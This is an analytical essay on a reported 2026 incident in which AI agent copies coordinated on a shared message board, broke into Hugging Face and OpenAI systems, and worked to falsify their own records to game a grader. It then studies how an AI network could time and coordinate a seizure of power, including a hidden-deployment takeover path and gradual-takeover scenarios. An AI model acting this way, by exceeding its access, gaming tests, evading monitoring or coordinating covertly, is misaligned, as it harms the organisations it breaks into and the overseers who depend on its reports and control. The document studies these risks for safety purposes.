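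About 95% of these agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the flaw does not allow the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to find the board. The network therefore consisted largely of persistent copies that were stuck, had time left and had the same goal, which made cooperation unusually easy.

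### How the investigators reconstructed it

Three researchers pieced together most of what happened: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. By their last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, most of them very long. To check how complete the collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They found a definite or likely author for 99.

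Nobody could read that much in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The copies made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that their findings may make the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the intrusion, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

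A word like "owner" or "veto" in a message proves little by itself. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said that before the third visit the team did not know how much of this language was functional and how much was play-acting. The team found out by matching messages with the agents that wrote and read them, and by following projects from one agent to the next. Because the percentages depend on automatic classification, cases in which one agent visibly changed what it was doing because of another's message are better evidence of organisation.

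### From a call for help to delegation

The main message board began with an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. The agent discovered that it could write to a software repository that all the agents used. About seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it realised that other agents might see what it wrote there and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and within six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

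Nobody had planned this growth. The founder thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, and did not realise that its own message had prompted them. Other agents had started a similar board in the same repository about five hours earlier, but it never became as popular.

About ten hours after the call for help, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, so it could work for far longer. It introduced itself and asked for notes. The founder decided that the new agent could take over its research and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent saw from the file that the founder had already inspected one piece of software, so it did not repeat the inspection.

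A copy normally loses what it has learned when its run ends. The handover let work continue after the agent that started it had finished its run, and it gave an overview of the board's projects to an agent that had time to use it.

The successor soon decided it should build a way to delegate instead of doing everything itself. It thought it could coordinate a broad coalition, but saw "too many duplicate efforts" on the board. It then sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, and many of those agents passed parts of the work on to others. Nobody had appointed it, and it had no evident way to make anyone obey.

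Wijk and colleagues estimate that this main coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was about 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were busier. Delegation gave it a wider reach than its share of assignments would imply. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to one of its assignments. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

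Even so, the coordinator was far from orchestrating the whole network. Nine out of ten assignments came from other agents, and many agents were working on the main projects before the coordinator took them up. Most messages were not orders. About 37,000 shared information or ideas and 19,000 asked a question or made a request, while only 3,800 were openly about coordination, such as a plan, a claim to a task or an order to wait. That count is based on how a message begins, so it misses assignments worded as replies.

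The coordinator did not set the network's priorities either. More than 15% of the coordinator's assignments concerned ways to falsify the agents' own records, a larger share than on the board as a whole.

### Holds, vetoes and owners

Agents that shared a tool could easily interfere with one another's use of it, so they developed a few rules. An owner decided who could use a shared resource. HOLD meant the others should wait, GO meant they could proceed, and VETO meant a proposal should not go ahead.

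In one case, a shared file had disappeared and the agent that owned it had stopped responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was allowed to write to that location. The teammate recalled an earlier case in which an agent had waited for a while and then acted. It announced a countdown so that others could object, and when no one did, it restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate for taking over and made no changes itself.

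Another agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a data set. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering. The first agent obeyed, although the email account it had planned to use belonged to a system that agents had already broken into.

The rules also failed fairly often. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had changed its team's files despite its hold. During the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent complained that another agent's programs were blocking its team's work and that their owner had ignored requests to pause. OpenAI concluded that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

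A veto is of little use if agents cannot tell who sent it. On the morning of 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. Within about an hour, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted the keys needed to check their signatures and had signed 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

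### What grew from below

Agents invented the personal mailbox at least twice. On the evening of 9 July, one agent set up a place on the board where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea because the main list of messages had become too long. Later that day, another agent saw a mailbox that was seven minutes old, decided to follow the new convention and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, agents had posted about 19,500 messages in mailboxes.

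New terms had spread in a similar way on the German wikis a few weeks earlier. The July transcripts also include the agents' reasoning. The agent that copied the mailbox expected it to be shorter to read than the full list, so it was solving a problem as well as copying.

The move to Hugging Face also came mostly from ordinary agents rather than coordinators. On 9 July, the board's founder asked whether anyone had access to a restricted data set there. The next day, an agent called 38148c found working credentials, probably after the coordinator of the project, which was still small, gave it an assignment. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it. A third then left its previous project, alerted the others and created a place on the board to organise the work.

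Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that had been on the board since before the intrusion began. In the course of that day, the share of them taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, though some joined only briefly. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found these reasons, and an agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader | 97 |
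| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program in their own task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, three quarters of the agents joined without an assignment, and hearing about the opening was enough to prompt them. What other agents were doing also influenced them. One agent reasoned that the intrusion was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Cotra told Dwarkesh that most participants seemed to be relatively new arrivals that found an attack in progress and joined in.

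But some agents soon began to coordinate the intrusion. JAN183411, which made the next technical breakthrough, and another agent called LILY began assigning others to particular "lanes" of work. When JAN183411 asked the swarm to hold while it prepared its next step, another agent reasoned that it should respect the request and ask permission before continuing.

The main coordinator did not lead this effort. It sent some agents to check whether Hugging Face was connected to its own projects, and seems to have stopped looking into it when they found no connection. So the network could start its largest project without its most active coordinator, but that project had other coordinators almost from the beginning.

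### What a coordinator added

The best evidence that a coordinator is useful comes from a line of research that the other agents had largely dropped. Agent 49903 had proposed experiments to learn what the grader did after an agent submitted its answer. The system shut an agent down once it had submitted, so the results could help only the others, and an agent that made a mistake could lose its own score. Several agents with little budget left tried the experiments on the morning of 9 July. They showed that the idea could work but learned few details, and interest faded.

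The main coordinator read the early reports and decided the work was important. It put a series of agents in charge and told them to recruit others that had nearly used up their budgets. Several attempts failed on 10 July, but early on 11 July one recruit succeeded with technical help from about half a dozen agents, and gave the board a small piece of genuine information about the grader. Without the coordinator, the project might well have ended two days earlier, because no agent with an ordinary budget had much reason to keep it going.

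Recruiters could be insistent. One agent had agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The agent noted that it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but decided to go ahead.

Others refused. One of them, 49903, had started the experiments but withdrew from a more ambitious one when its turn came. It put the risk of spoiling its result at perhaps more than 20%, and the chance that the experiment would be of any use at less than 5%.

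Agents sometimes volunteered without being asked by a coordinator. They had run the first of these experiments on their own initiative, and in another project one ordinary agent persuaded another to try something that apparently ended the second agent's run permanently.

Having a coordinator did not guarantee progress either. OpenAI's system sometimes reset the agents' computing environments, and the agents tried to predict when this would happen. The main coordinator put one agent in charge of the problem, but it tried many approaches and made little progress. After large waves of resets that the agents had not anticipated, several of them began to build monitoring tools. One agent, which the coordinator does not seem to have chosen, built a system that worked.

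Publishing a discovery in a usable form may have mattered as much as assigning the work. At least three agents seem to have found a way to falsify parts of their records before the agent whose version spread, although the reconstructed times may be wrong. That agent's version included ready-made code, and several other agents soon reproduced it and posted their results. The earlier agents do not appear to have posted anything comparable.

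### A mistake that everyone shared

Within about four hours of the first message, the agents knew how to produce an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted for any task. They kept working for days because they believed the grader would also check the record of each agent's actions and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. This belief came from the paper that introduced ExploitGym and from code published online. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so all the agents' later work brought "no improvement on evaluation score", as OpenAI put it.

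Having more than a thousand agents did not help the network correct the error, because they relied on the same published sources. The founder passed the error on at the handover by telling its successor that the grader was strict. The coordinators then organised much of the work around the error.

An agent could have learned the truth by submitting the answer and seeing its score, but the system would have shut it down by then. The experiments on the grader were partly an attempt to get round this, but they had not settled the question by 13 July. Carlini's compiler team had a person outside it who noticed when its measure of progress stopped working, but the July network had nobody in that role.

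The error only slowed the agents down. If agents were trying to seize power, a shared false belief about how an opponent would respond could make them fail, and adding more copies that rely on the same sources would be unlikely to correct it.

### When most of the agents stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, and activity on the board fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process probably ended their runs, because the agents had not discussed many of them running out of budget at once. The eleven agents that an AI analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the Hugging Face intrusion had all stopped by early that morning.

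Many ordinary agents stopped along with the coordinators, so activity would have fallen anyway, and the drop does not show how much the network depended on its coordinators. The intrusion had also produced little that helped with the grader, which gave the remaining agents less reason to continue. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked them out. To isolate the coordinators' effect, someone would have to stop only the coordinators in one run and the same number of ordinary agents in another. OpenAI has deactivated the research model and restricted access to it, so outside researchers cannot try this with the original agents.

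The remaining agents carried on after the leading coordinators had gone, and they could still read the notes, tools and partial results on the board. OpenAI lists further intrusions at Hugging Face through the rest of 12 July and into the next day, including access to its internal network and source code. On 13 July, a new coordinator emerged that directed attacks on OpenAI's own software repository and was among the first agents to sign its messages.

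### The agents that came afterwards

The board remained useful to agents that had no contact with those that set it up. On 19 July, copies of a different OpenAI model, in a separate test run, found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in the repository. OpenAI reports that they used these to regain administrator access to the repository. According to Wijk and colleagues, another later group rediscovered the message board and adopted the practice of signing messages. This was stigmergy between groups of agents that didn't have to be running at the same time, and it required no coordinator or handover.

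Cotra, who knows the events of 19 July only from OpenAI's account, thinks the later agents also completed a project the first group had left unfinished. They gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers as well. A security alert went off at about noon UTC that day, and OpenAI's staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later.

Erasing the agents' shared messages had not prevented any of this. Agents had used the same repository as a message board since May, while OpenAI was still training some of them. After an outage on 4 July, the company rebuilt the repository, which erased the messages. By 8 July, agents had started a new board. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The model kept its tendency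 to look for other agents and work with them even after the messages were erased.

The agents could not have learned a plan for the whole episode in training because, as Cotra pointed out, they had never carried out such an attack there. The coordinators had plans for particular projects and the board held many partial results, but no agent or document is known to have contained a plan for everything the network did. The network could operate without one partly because its projects could proceed side by side. A breakthrough in any one might have been enough, and the agents did not have to complete them all in a fixed order.

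### Halfway to a takeover?

Cotra, speaking only for herself, said the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was comparing it with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, when typically a single agent altered a test or read a forbidden file. The July network had over a thousand agents, and its projects outlasted many of them. "Halfway" describes how far the agents' behaviour had moved, not a probability.

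In her scenario, the agents first take over an AI company:

1. Agents maintain a hidden deployment, meaning copies that keep running on the company's computers without its knowledge.
2. They weaken the security and monitoring systems that could reveal it.
3. They bring in newer and more capable models as the company develops them.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work to these models, until the hidden network controls the company and the development of future AI.
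5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems, and the network can then seize power.

At the end of August 2026, Cotra expected the most advanced agents to be capable of the first step within six months, but she did not predict a takeover by then. The agents of 19 July had access that might have helped with the first two steps, but they did not stay hidden. The later steps also depend on people, because the company would have to keep supplying computing power and handing work to systems it did not know were compromised.

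One objection is that the agents were only trying to get a good test score. OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, models were over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

Cotra answers that the agents' activities had already gone beyond their aim. Many agents, she says, sought access and general capabilities because these might help the collective, without a definite idea of how. The reasons the agents gave for joining the intrusion partly support her. But the main coordinator, which had the most ambitious projects, lost interest in Hugging Face when it appeared irrelevant to the test, whereas an agent trying to take power would have had every reason to stay.

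The agents were not pursuing a long-term strategy against people either. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did. They also found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to escape human notice, although the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks. Cotra considers this indifference to humans perhaps the most important mitigating factor. She also thinks it is fragile, because the agents got their idea of the grader from a paper. If the paper had described human reviewers, she argues, the agents would probably have put similar effort into deceiving people. This is plausible, since the same models can reason about people quite well in conversation, but it is a guess that nobody has tested.

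A third reply is that the agents had learned to collaborate in training. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that the improvised message boards began as a generalisation of that training. Patel likewise suggested to Cotra that the agents might have been willing to make sacrifices because of earlier training in which a group shared its reward. If so, the incident is only weak evidence that agents without such training would organise themselves. That is only moderately reassuring, because companies get more work out of agents that collaborate and so have good commercial reasons to keep training them to do it.

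## Timing, secrecy and resistance in a seizure of power

The agents of July 2026 could learn from failed attempts. A failure usually ended one agent's run, and the others read about it and tried something else. The teams that built compilers and browsers had a similar advantage, since they could repeat a failed test as often as they liked.

A network that tried to seize power suddenly would have few chances to try again. Enough of its members would have to act at about the same time, because opponents can stop a few isolated attempts one by one. Each early attempt also warns opponents, who then fix the weakness it exploited. A network could therefore have every skill it needs and still fail because its members acted on different days.

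### Ten sites on the same day

Suppose a network has one copy at each of ten sites, and its attempt succeeds only if at least eight copies act on the same day. Each site has a 30% chance of an opening each day, independently of the other sites, and an opening lasts only that day. Each copy sees only its own site and acts whenever it has an opening.

The chance that exactly k sites have an opening on a given day is C(10, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k sites out of ten. For eight, nine and ten sites together, this gives

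0.00145 + 0.00014 + 0.00001 = 0.0016

The attempt therefore succeeds on about 0.16% of days, or one in 630. On an average day, three copies act, fail and expose themselves. The chance that at least one does so on the first day is 97%.

Even a modest response by the opponent makes the network's odds much worse. If early attempts lead the opponent to tighten security so that each site has an opening on 20% of days instead of 30%, eight or more sites will have openings on the same day only about 0.008% of the time, or once in 35 years.

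A signal that every copy can see would remove the timing problem. For example, a counter could display how many sites have an opening, and no copy would act until it reached eight. The copies would still have to wait 21 months on average, but none would reveal the attempt before then. The counter holds only a single number, so it wouldn't give any copy a world model.

A date fixed in advance would not work here, because only three sites on average would have an opening on that date. It would work if each copy could keep its opening once it had appeared, since there would then be a 96% chance that at least eight were ready after a week. However, the opponent would have that week to find them.

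Either way, something has to choose when to act. Whoever sets the threshold at eight sites must know that eight are enough, which requires a judgement about the whole undertaking and the opponent. That judgement could come from an orchestrator, from instructions that every copy carries, or from a document in the shared medium, but not from looking at one site.

### Common knowledge and lost messages

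A copy that sees the signal also has to be confident that the others have seen it and will act. An announcement in a full room becomes common knowledge because everyone hears it and sees everyone else hearing it. Private letters can give everyone the same news, but no recipient can be sure that the other letters arrived.

In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game to show how much this can matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through it with two players called Lizzi and Joanna. In a simplified version, an opening exists 49% of the time, and only Lizzi can see whether it does. If both act when there is an opening, each gains 2 points. A player who acts alone, or when there is no opening, loses 4. A player who waits loses nothing.

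When there is an opening, Lizzi's computer automatically sends Joanna a message. Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message gets lost, as 1% of them do. Each player can see how many messages her own computer has sent. They then reason as follows:

1. If Joanna has received nothing, there is almost certainly no opening, so she waits.
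2. If Lizzi has sent one message and heard nothing back, either her message or Joanna's reply got lost. Her own message is slightly more likely to be the lost one (50.25%), because there would have been no reply to lose unless it had arrived. In that case Joanna is waiting, and Lizzi would lose 4 points by acting. She has at most a 49.75% chance of gaining 2, so she waits.
3. If Joanna has sent one confirmation and heard nothing back, Lizzi probably never received it. Lizzi is then in the position described in step 2 and will wait, so Joanna waits as well.
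4. The same argument applies to every higher number of messages.

The players therefore never act, even though an exchange averages about a hundred messages. They want exactly the same thing, and both know after the first message that there is an opening. According to the abstract of *Faulty Communication*, the failure persists with more realistic timing, and when more than two players hold public meetings that never include everyone.

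The result does not hold in every case. If the gain from joint success were much larger than the loss from acting alone, Lizzi could reasonably act in step 2. Real people who had exchanged fifty messages would probably act too, because few would follow the argument back to the first message.

The endless confirmations are also part of the problem. If the computers sent one message and no replies, Lizzi could act whenever there was an opening, and Joanna could act whenever a message arrived. They would act together on 99% of openings. But this works only if each expects the other to follow the rule, and copies of a model cannot always settle on a shared rule without communicating.

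A message board has some of the same weaknesses as private letters, because the copies read it at different times and may not be able to tell who has seen a new entry. A more conspicuous signal would help each copy know that the others had seen it, but an opponent would also be more likely to notice it.

### Acting on a quorum

Some organisms act together suddenly by following local rules. Many bacteria, for example, release a signalling chemical and change their behaviour once enough of it builds up around them, which happens only when many of them are nearby. Biologists call this **quorum sensing**.

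Honeybee swarms choose a new home in a similar way. Most of the bees never visit a possible site, and most of the scouts visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. Each scout dances to advertise the site it found, and dances more intensely if the site is better. Better sites therefore attract more scouts, and the swarm consistently agrees on the best one even though hardly any bee has compared two.

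In some insect colonies, the timing of a move depends on the number of scouts. *Initiation of Absconding-Swarm Emigration in the Social Wasp Polybia occidentalis* describes how scout bees favour a site where they meet enough other scouts, then return to the swarm and run over the resting bees, making short piping sounds. Finally, excited bees zigzag through the cluster, buzzing their wings, and the entire swarm takes off within a few minutes. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* explains that *Temnothorax* ant scouts lead nestmates slowly to a possible nest until enough scouts are doing so, and then begin to carry them there, which is faster.

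A group can choose when to act without a leader, as honeybee scouts do when they pick a nest site. But the scouts gather at the site they are judging, so each can estimate how many others are there by looking around. AI copies running in ten separate places would need a shared medium to count themselves. An opponent who could read that medium would know how close the network was to acting, and one who could write to it could set off the attempt too early or keep it from starting. The bees also take hours or days to choose a site, and nobody is trying to stop them.

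### Crowds with thresholds

People often decide whether to join something risky based on how many others have joined. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group they must see join first.

His example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join because everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters.

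In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the second crowd, this happens at 1%, because only one of the 100 people has a threshold of 1 or lower.

The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Similarly, a population of AI copies that has always behaved well might be very close to mass action. If mass action did occur, it would not show that most of the copies had been inclined to start it.

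Copies of one model could have nearly the same threshold, which makes them an extreme case. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a group in which everybody would act as soon as one other person did, but nobody goes first.

Macy and Evtushenko also found that such cascades are less fragile if people are slightly unpredictable. Instead of a fixed threshold, they gave each simulated person a probability of acting:

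p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here T is the person's threshold and L is the share of the group already acting, both in percent, and a smaller m means more randomness. With m = 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees 1% of the group acting has a 45% chance of joining in each round. With a fixed threshold, that person would never join at that level. Because people can now join before their threshold is reached, a single missing threshold no longer stops the riot.

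They simulated groups of 100 whose thresholds averaged 25, with a standard deviation of 12.2. When thresholds were fixed, about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With the added randomness, every cascade reached everyone within about 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took about 10 rounds, while groups of ten remained very unpredictable. Since language models usually choose their words partly at random, a large network of copies might be more prone to cascades than Granovetter's example suggests.

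Randomness makes a cascade more likely to start but doesn't improve its timing. In these simulations, people lose nothing by acting early, and no opponent responds during the 25 rounds. In a seizure of power, the first copies to act would alert the opponent while most others were still waiting. The rush to join the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 looked much like a cascade, and it began when one agent happened to find a way in.

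Cascades do have one advantage in secrecy, because there is no plot to discover beforehand. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that such spontaneous starts may explain why the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union surprised almost everyone.

### Coups

Military coups are the closest historical parallel to a sudden seizure by a small part of a large organisation. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied them using data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He examines the Soviet coup of 1991 and seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 in detail, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

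Singh argues that a coup is less like a battle or an election than a coordination game, in which people want to do what they expect others to do. Officers don't want to be on the losing side, and they fear a civil war. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he recalled that some officers told him they had backed the side that seemed to be winning, though they would have preferred the other.

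This explains why plotters try to capture the radio station. A broadcast announcing that the coup has already succeeded reaches everyone at once, and every officer knows that the others have heard it. If the officers believe the announcement, their belief can make it true. Singh also found that coups by senior generals succeed more often than coups by junior officers, which he attributes to the generals' greater control over what other officers hear and believe.

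A coup can fail even when the country's top officers support it, as the Soviet coup of 1991 did within days. In Singh's account, Boris Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters had little support, until the plotters doubted that their own troops would obey and called off the attack on the parliament.

Critics think Singh gives too much weight to the message. Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, objects that seven of the eight detailed cases come from one country and that the data leave out the coups of the 1920s and 1930s. In Tokyo in 1936, some undecided officers were starting to lean towards the rebels when the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. The officers regarded him as divine, so nobody who mattered could support the rebels after that. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites a 1967 coup attempt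 in Ghana that collapsed when loyal middle-ranking officers arrested the plotters, even though the plotters had controlled the messages.

In Turkey in 2016, soldiers seized major broadcasters, but President Erdoğan reached the public by mobile phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. When there are many channels, capturing one does not create common knowledge. An AI network might find it harder to create that knowledge than past human plotters did, unless it controlled most of what people and other AI systems could read.

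Singh puts the success rate of coups during the Cold War at about half. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk, so the rate measures how much risk they accept and would be a poor guide to an AI network's chances. In Capozza's model, a group's influence comes from its weapons, its command of others and its closeness to the centre of power, and additional people without these do not increase it.

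### Uprisings without leaders

Leaderless movements have sometimes succeeded where Singh's evidence might suggest they would fail. In 1999, demonstrators from a loose international network shut down a World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle. Schneier on Security's *Book Review* (2017) notes that the Cairo protests of 2011 came together within days through loose coordination on Facebook and Twitter. Several Arab rulers fell that year, including the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt.

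The Seattle demonstrators did not have to choose a time and place, because the World Trade Organization had published them. People can therefore use an opponent's calendar to coordinate without a leader or secret messages. This works for a gathering that benefits from publicity, but when a seizure of power depends on surprise, the opponent can also guess the date and prepare for it.

The presidents of Tunisia and Egypt fell partly because their armed forces moved against them. Singh counts both events, and the "people power" uprising in the Philippines, as coups as well as mass protests. Koehler and Albrecht, in *Revolutions and the Military*, call such interventions "endgame coups" and find that the military leaders typically wanted to preserve the regime's authoritarian structure. The crowds could make a ruler's position untenable, but an organisation with a chain of command was ready to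 take over.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci studied several of these movements for *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). She interviewed and observed protesters in Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013, analysed a survey of more than a thousand participants in Cairo's Tahrir Square protests, and visited several other countries in the region. She compares the internet to the Sherpas who carry oxygen and lay ropes on Mount Everest. With their help, inexperienced climbers can get very high but may be unable to cope when something goes wrong.

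In Tufekci's account, older movements spent months on tedious organising, which taught their members to make decisions together. The American civil rights movement moved from bus boycotts to sit-ins, freedom rides and citywide campaigns between 1955 and 1964. Networked movements often began with an inventive and spectacular action but could not change tactics afterwards, which she calls **tactical freeze**. Having no leaders meant that opponents could not weaken them by removing one, as a passage quoted in Working Library's *Tactical freeze* points out, but it also left them unable to negotiate with opponents or among themselves.

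Her evidence does not prove that leaderless groups must freeze, and she warns against calling the movements she studied failures, since a large protest may be only the beginning of a longer process. Those movements also shared a political culture that distrusted authority. Copies of a model might not share that distrust, and in July 2026 the agents readily accepted coordinators. But the copies would need to change tactics sooner than protesters do, because an opponent that survived their opening move would start to adapt within hours.

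### Hundreds of millions of copies

The best-known argument that copies of an AI could overpower humanity relies on their numbers. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), assumes that a human-level system takes 10³⁰ computing operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computers used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could also earn money to pay for more. Karnofsky concludes that they could defeat humanity even if none were smarter than a person.

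In his scenario, the copies mostly behave well while people spread them through the economy, much as a discontented population holds off revolting until it sees a chance to win. They then need one or more "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers, make plans and build equipment without risking a shutdown. Once the headquarters is strong enough, AI systems elsewhere coordinate with it.

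Karnofsky assumes that the AI copies coordinate, and suggests only in a footnote that they might do so by emailing one another. That may not be enough, because in the electronic mail game, players can fail to coordinate when they can't be sure their last message arrived. Managing the copies would also be difficult, because hundreds of millions of workers need some division of labour and every change of plan has to reach them all.

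The copies probably wouldn't need a single headquarters either. Karnofsky allows for several, some of them hidden on hardware that people believe they control. Spreading out would make the network harder to destroy, since opponents would have no single centre to attack, but it would also make timing much harder than it would be with one headquarters, as in the case of the ten sites.

Having many sites can sometimes solve the timing problem without any signal. If the network needed any eight sites out of thirty, instead of eight out of ten, enough of them would have an opening on 72% of days. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest if the sites can replace one another, and weaker if power depends on a few particular positions, as in Capozza's model, because millions of copies elsewhere could not make up for a missing position.

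Defenders of the argument can reply that AI copies, unlike human plotters, share the same motives and knowledge, so they may not need to recruit each other. This would remove a major risk, since a colonel who wants to recruit another officer has to reveal the plot to someone who may report it.

But shared motives don't determine when to act. Lizzi and Joanna still wait even though they want exactly the same thing and know it. A shared method of reasoning would help more if it led every copy to the same rule for responding to a signal.

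Secrecy also becomes harder to maintain as the number of copies grows, unless they behave extremely consistently. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 0.1% chance of alerting a human, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so. Near-identical copies are not independent, so they might all stay silent, as the agents of July 2026 did.

The similarity of the copies could also help the defenders. An AI company that holds the same model can run a copy in isolation, show it a false signal and see how it responds. If the copy doesn't recognise the test, the company could discover the network's rule for acting before the network uses it.

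## Gaining power gradually, with nobody planning it

A network that never tried to seize power suddenly would not need a set date or a signal that opponents could discover. Several researchers describe how AI systems could come to control most of the world over years or decades, through steps that each look like ordinary business. Cotra's path through an AI company also takes time, but it begins with agents that hide on purpose. In the other accounts, the process can go far without any person or AI system intending the result.

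### Selection for influence

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, expects a slow loss of control that may end in a fast one. The slow loss happens because some goals are easier to measure than others. A police force can count the crimes people report more easily than the crimes it prevents, and it can improve the count by discouraging complaints. Machine learning makes organisations much better at achieving whatever they can measure, so companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and laws only appear to solve problems. People notice some of this and correct the measures, until the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

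This can happen without any AI system seeking power, but the second part of Christiano's account adds systems that do seek it. Training tries out many variations of a system and keeps those that score well. A variation that seeks influence for its own sake will also score well, because doing good work is a good way to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour may not remove it, because passing the test also helps it gain influence. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. He is somewhat reassured that training changes a system gradually, because the system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence.

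In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems gain the most by being useful for a long time. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes some of them fail, and the disruption makes others fail. At that point, the influence-seeking systems have nothing more to gain from behaving well. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure".

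The shock could solve the timing problem. Every system would learn of a major war at about the same time, and each could conclude for itself that its incentives had changed, so the systems would need neither an orchestrator nor a prior agreement. But each would have to judge whether society could still recover, which requires understanding the whole situation. Christiano assumes that the systems understand the world in detail. Systems that misjudged the moment would expose themselves, and he expects some early cases, such as an automated company that runs off with the money.

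He also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that nothing obeys it. One reader commented that the post's wording makes this outcome sound gentler than it is. By then, any army that mattered would consist of machines, so even a united humanity could not take back control by force. The machines would have decisive power if they acted as one side, but Christiano does not assume that they would.

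### Competition as the driving force

The process may not need systems that seek influence for its own sake. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines companies adopting software that first advises their managers and then replaces them. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated firms in construction, materials and manufacturing close deals faster than firms that wait for people, so they trade more and more with one another and can eventually operate without any outside input. Goods become so cheap and plentiful that courts can find no harm to act on. By the time people realise that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms too much to stop them, and the firms gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen.

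Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same, because the competition behind it does not depend on which firm takes which step. Shutting down one company would change little, since a competitor would take its place. Critch calls this a **robust agent-agnostic process**. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up.

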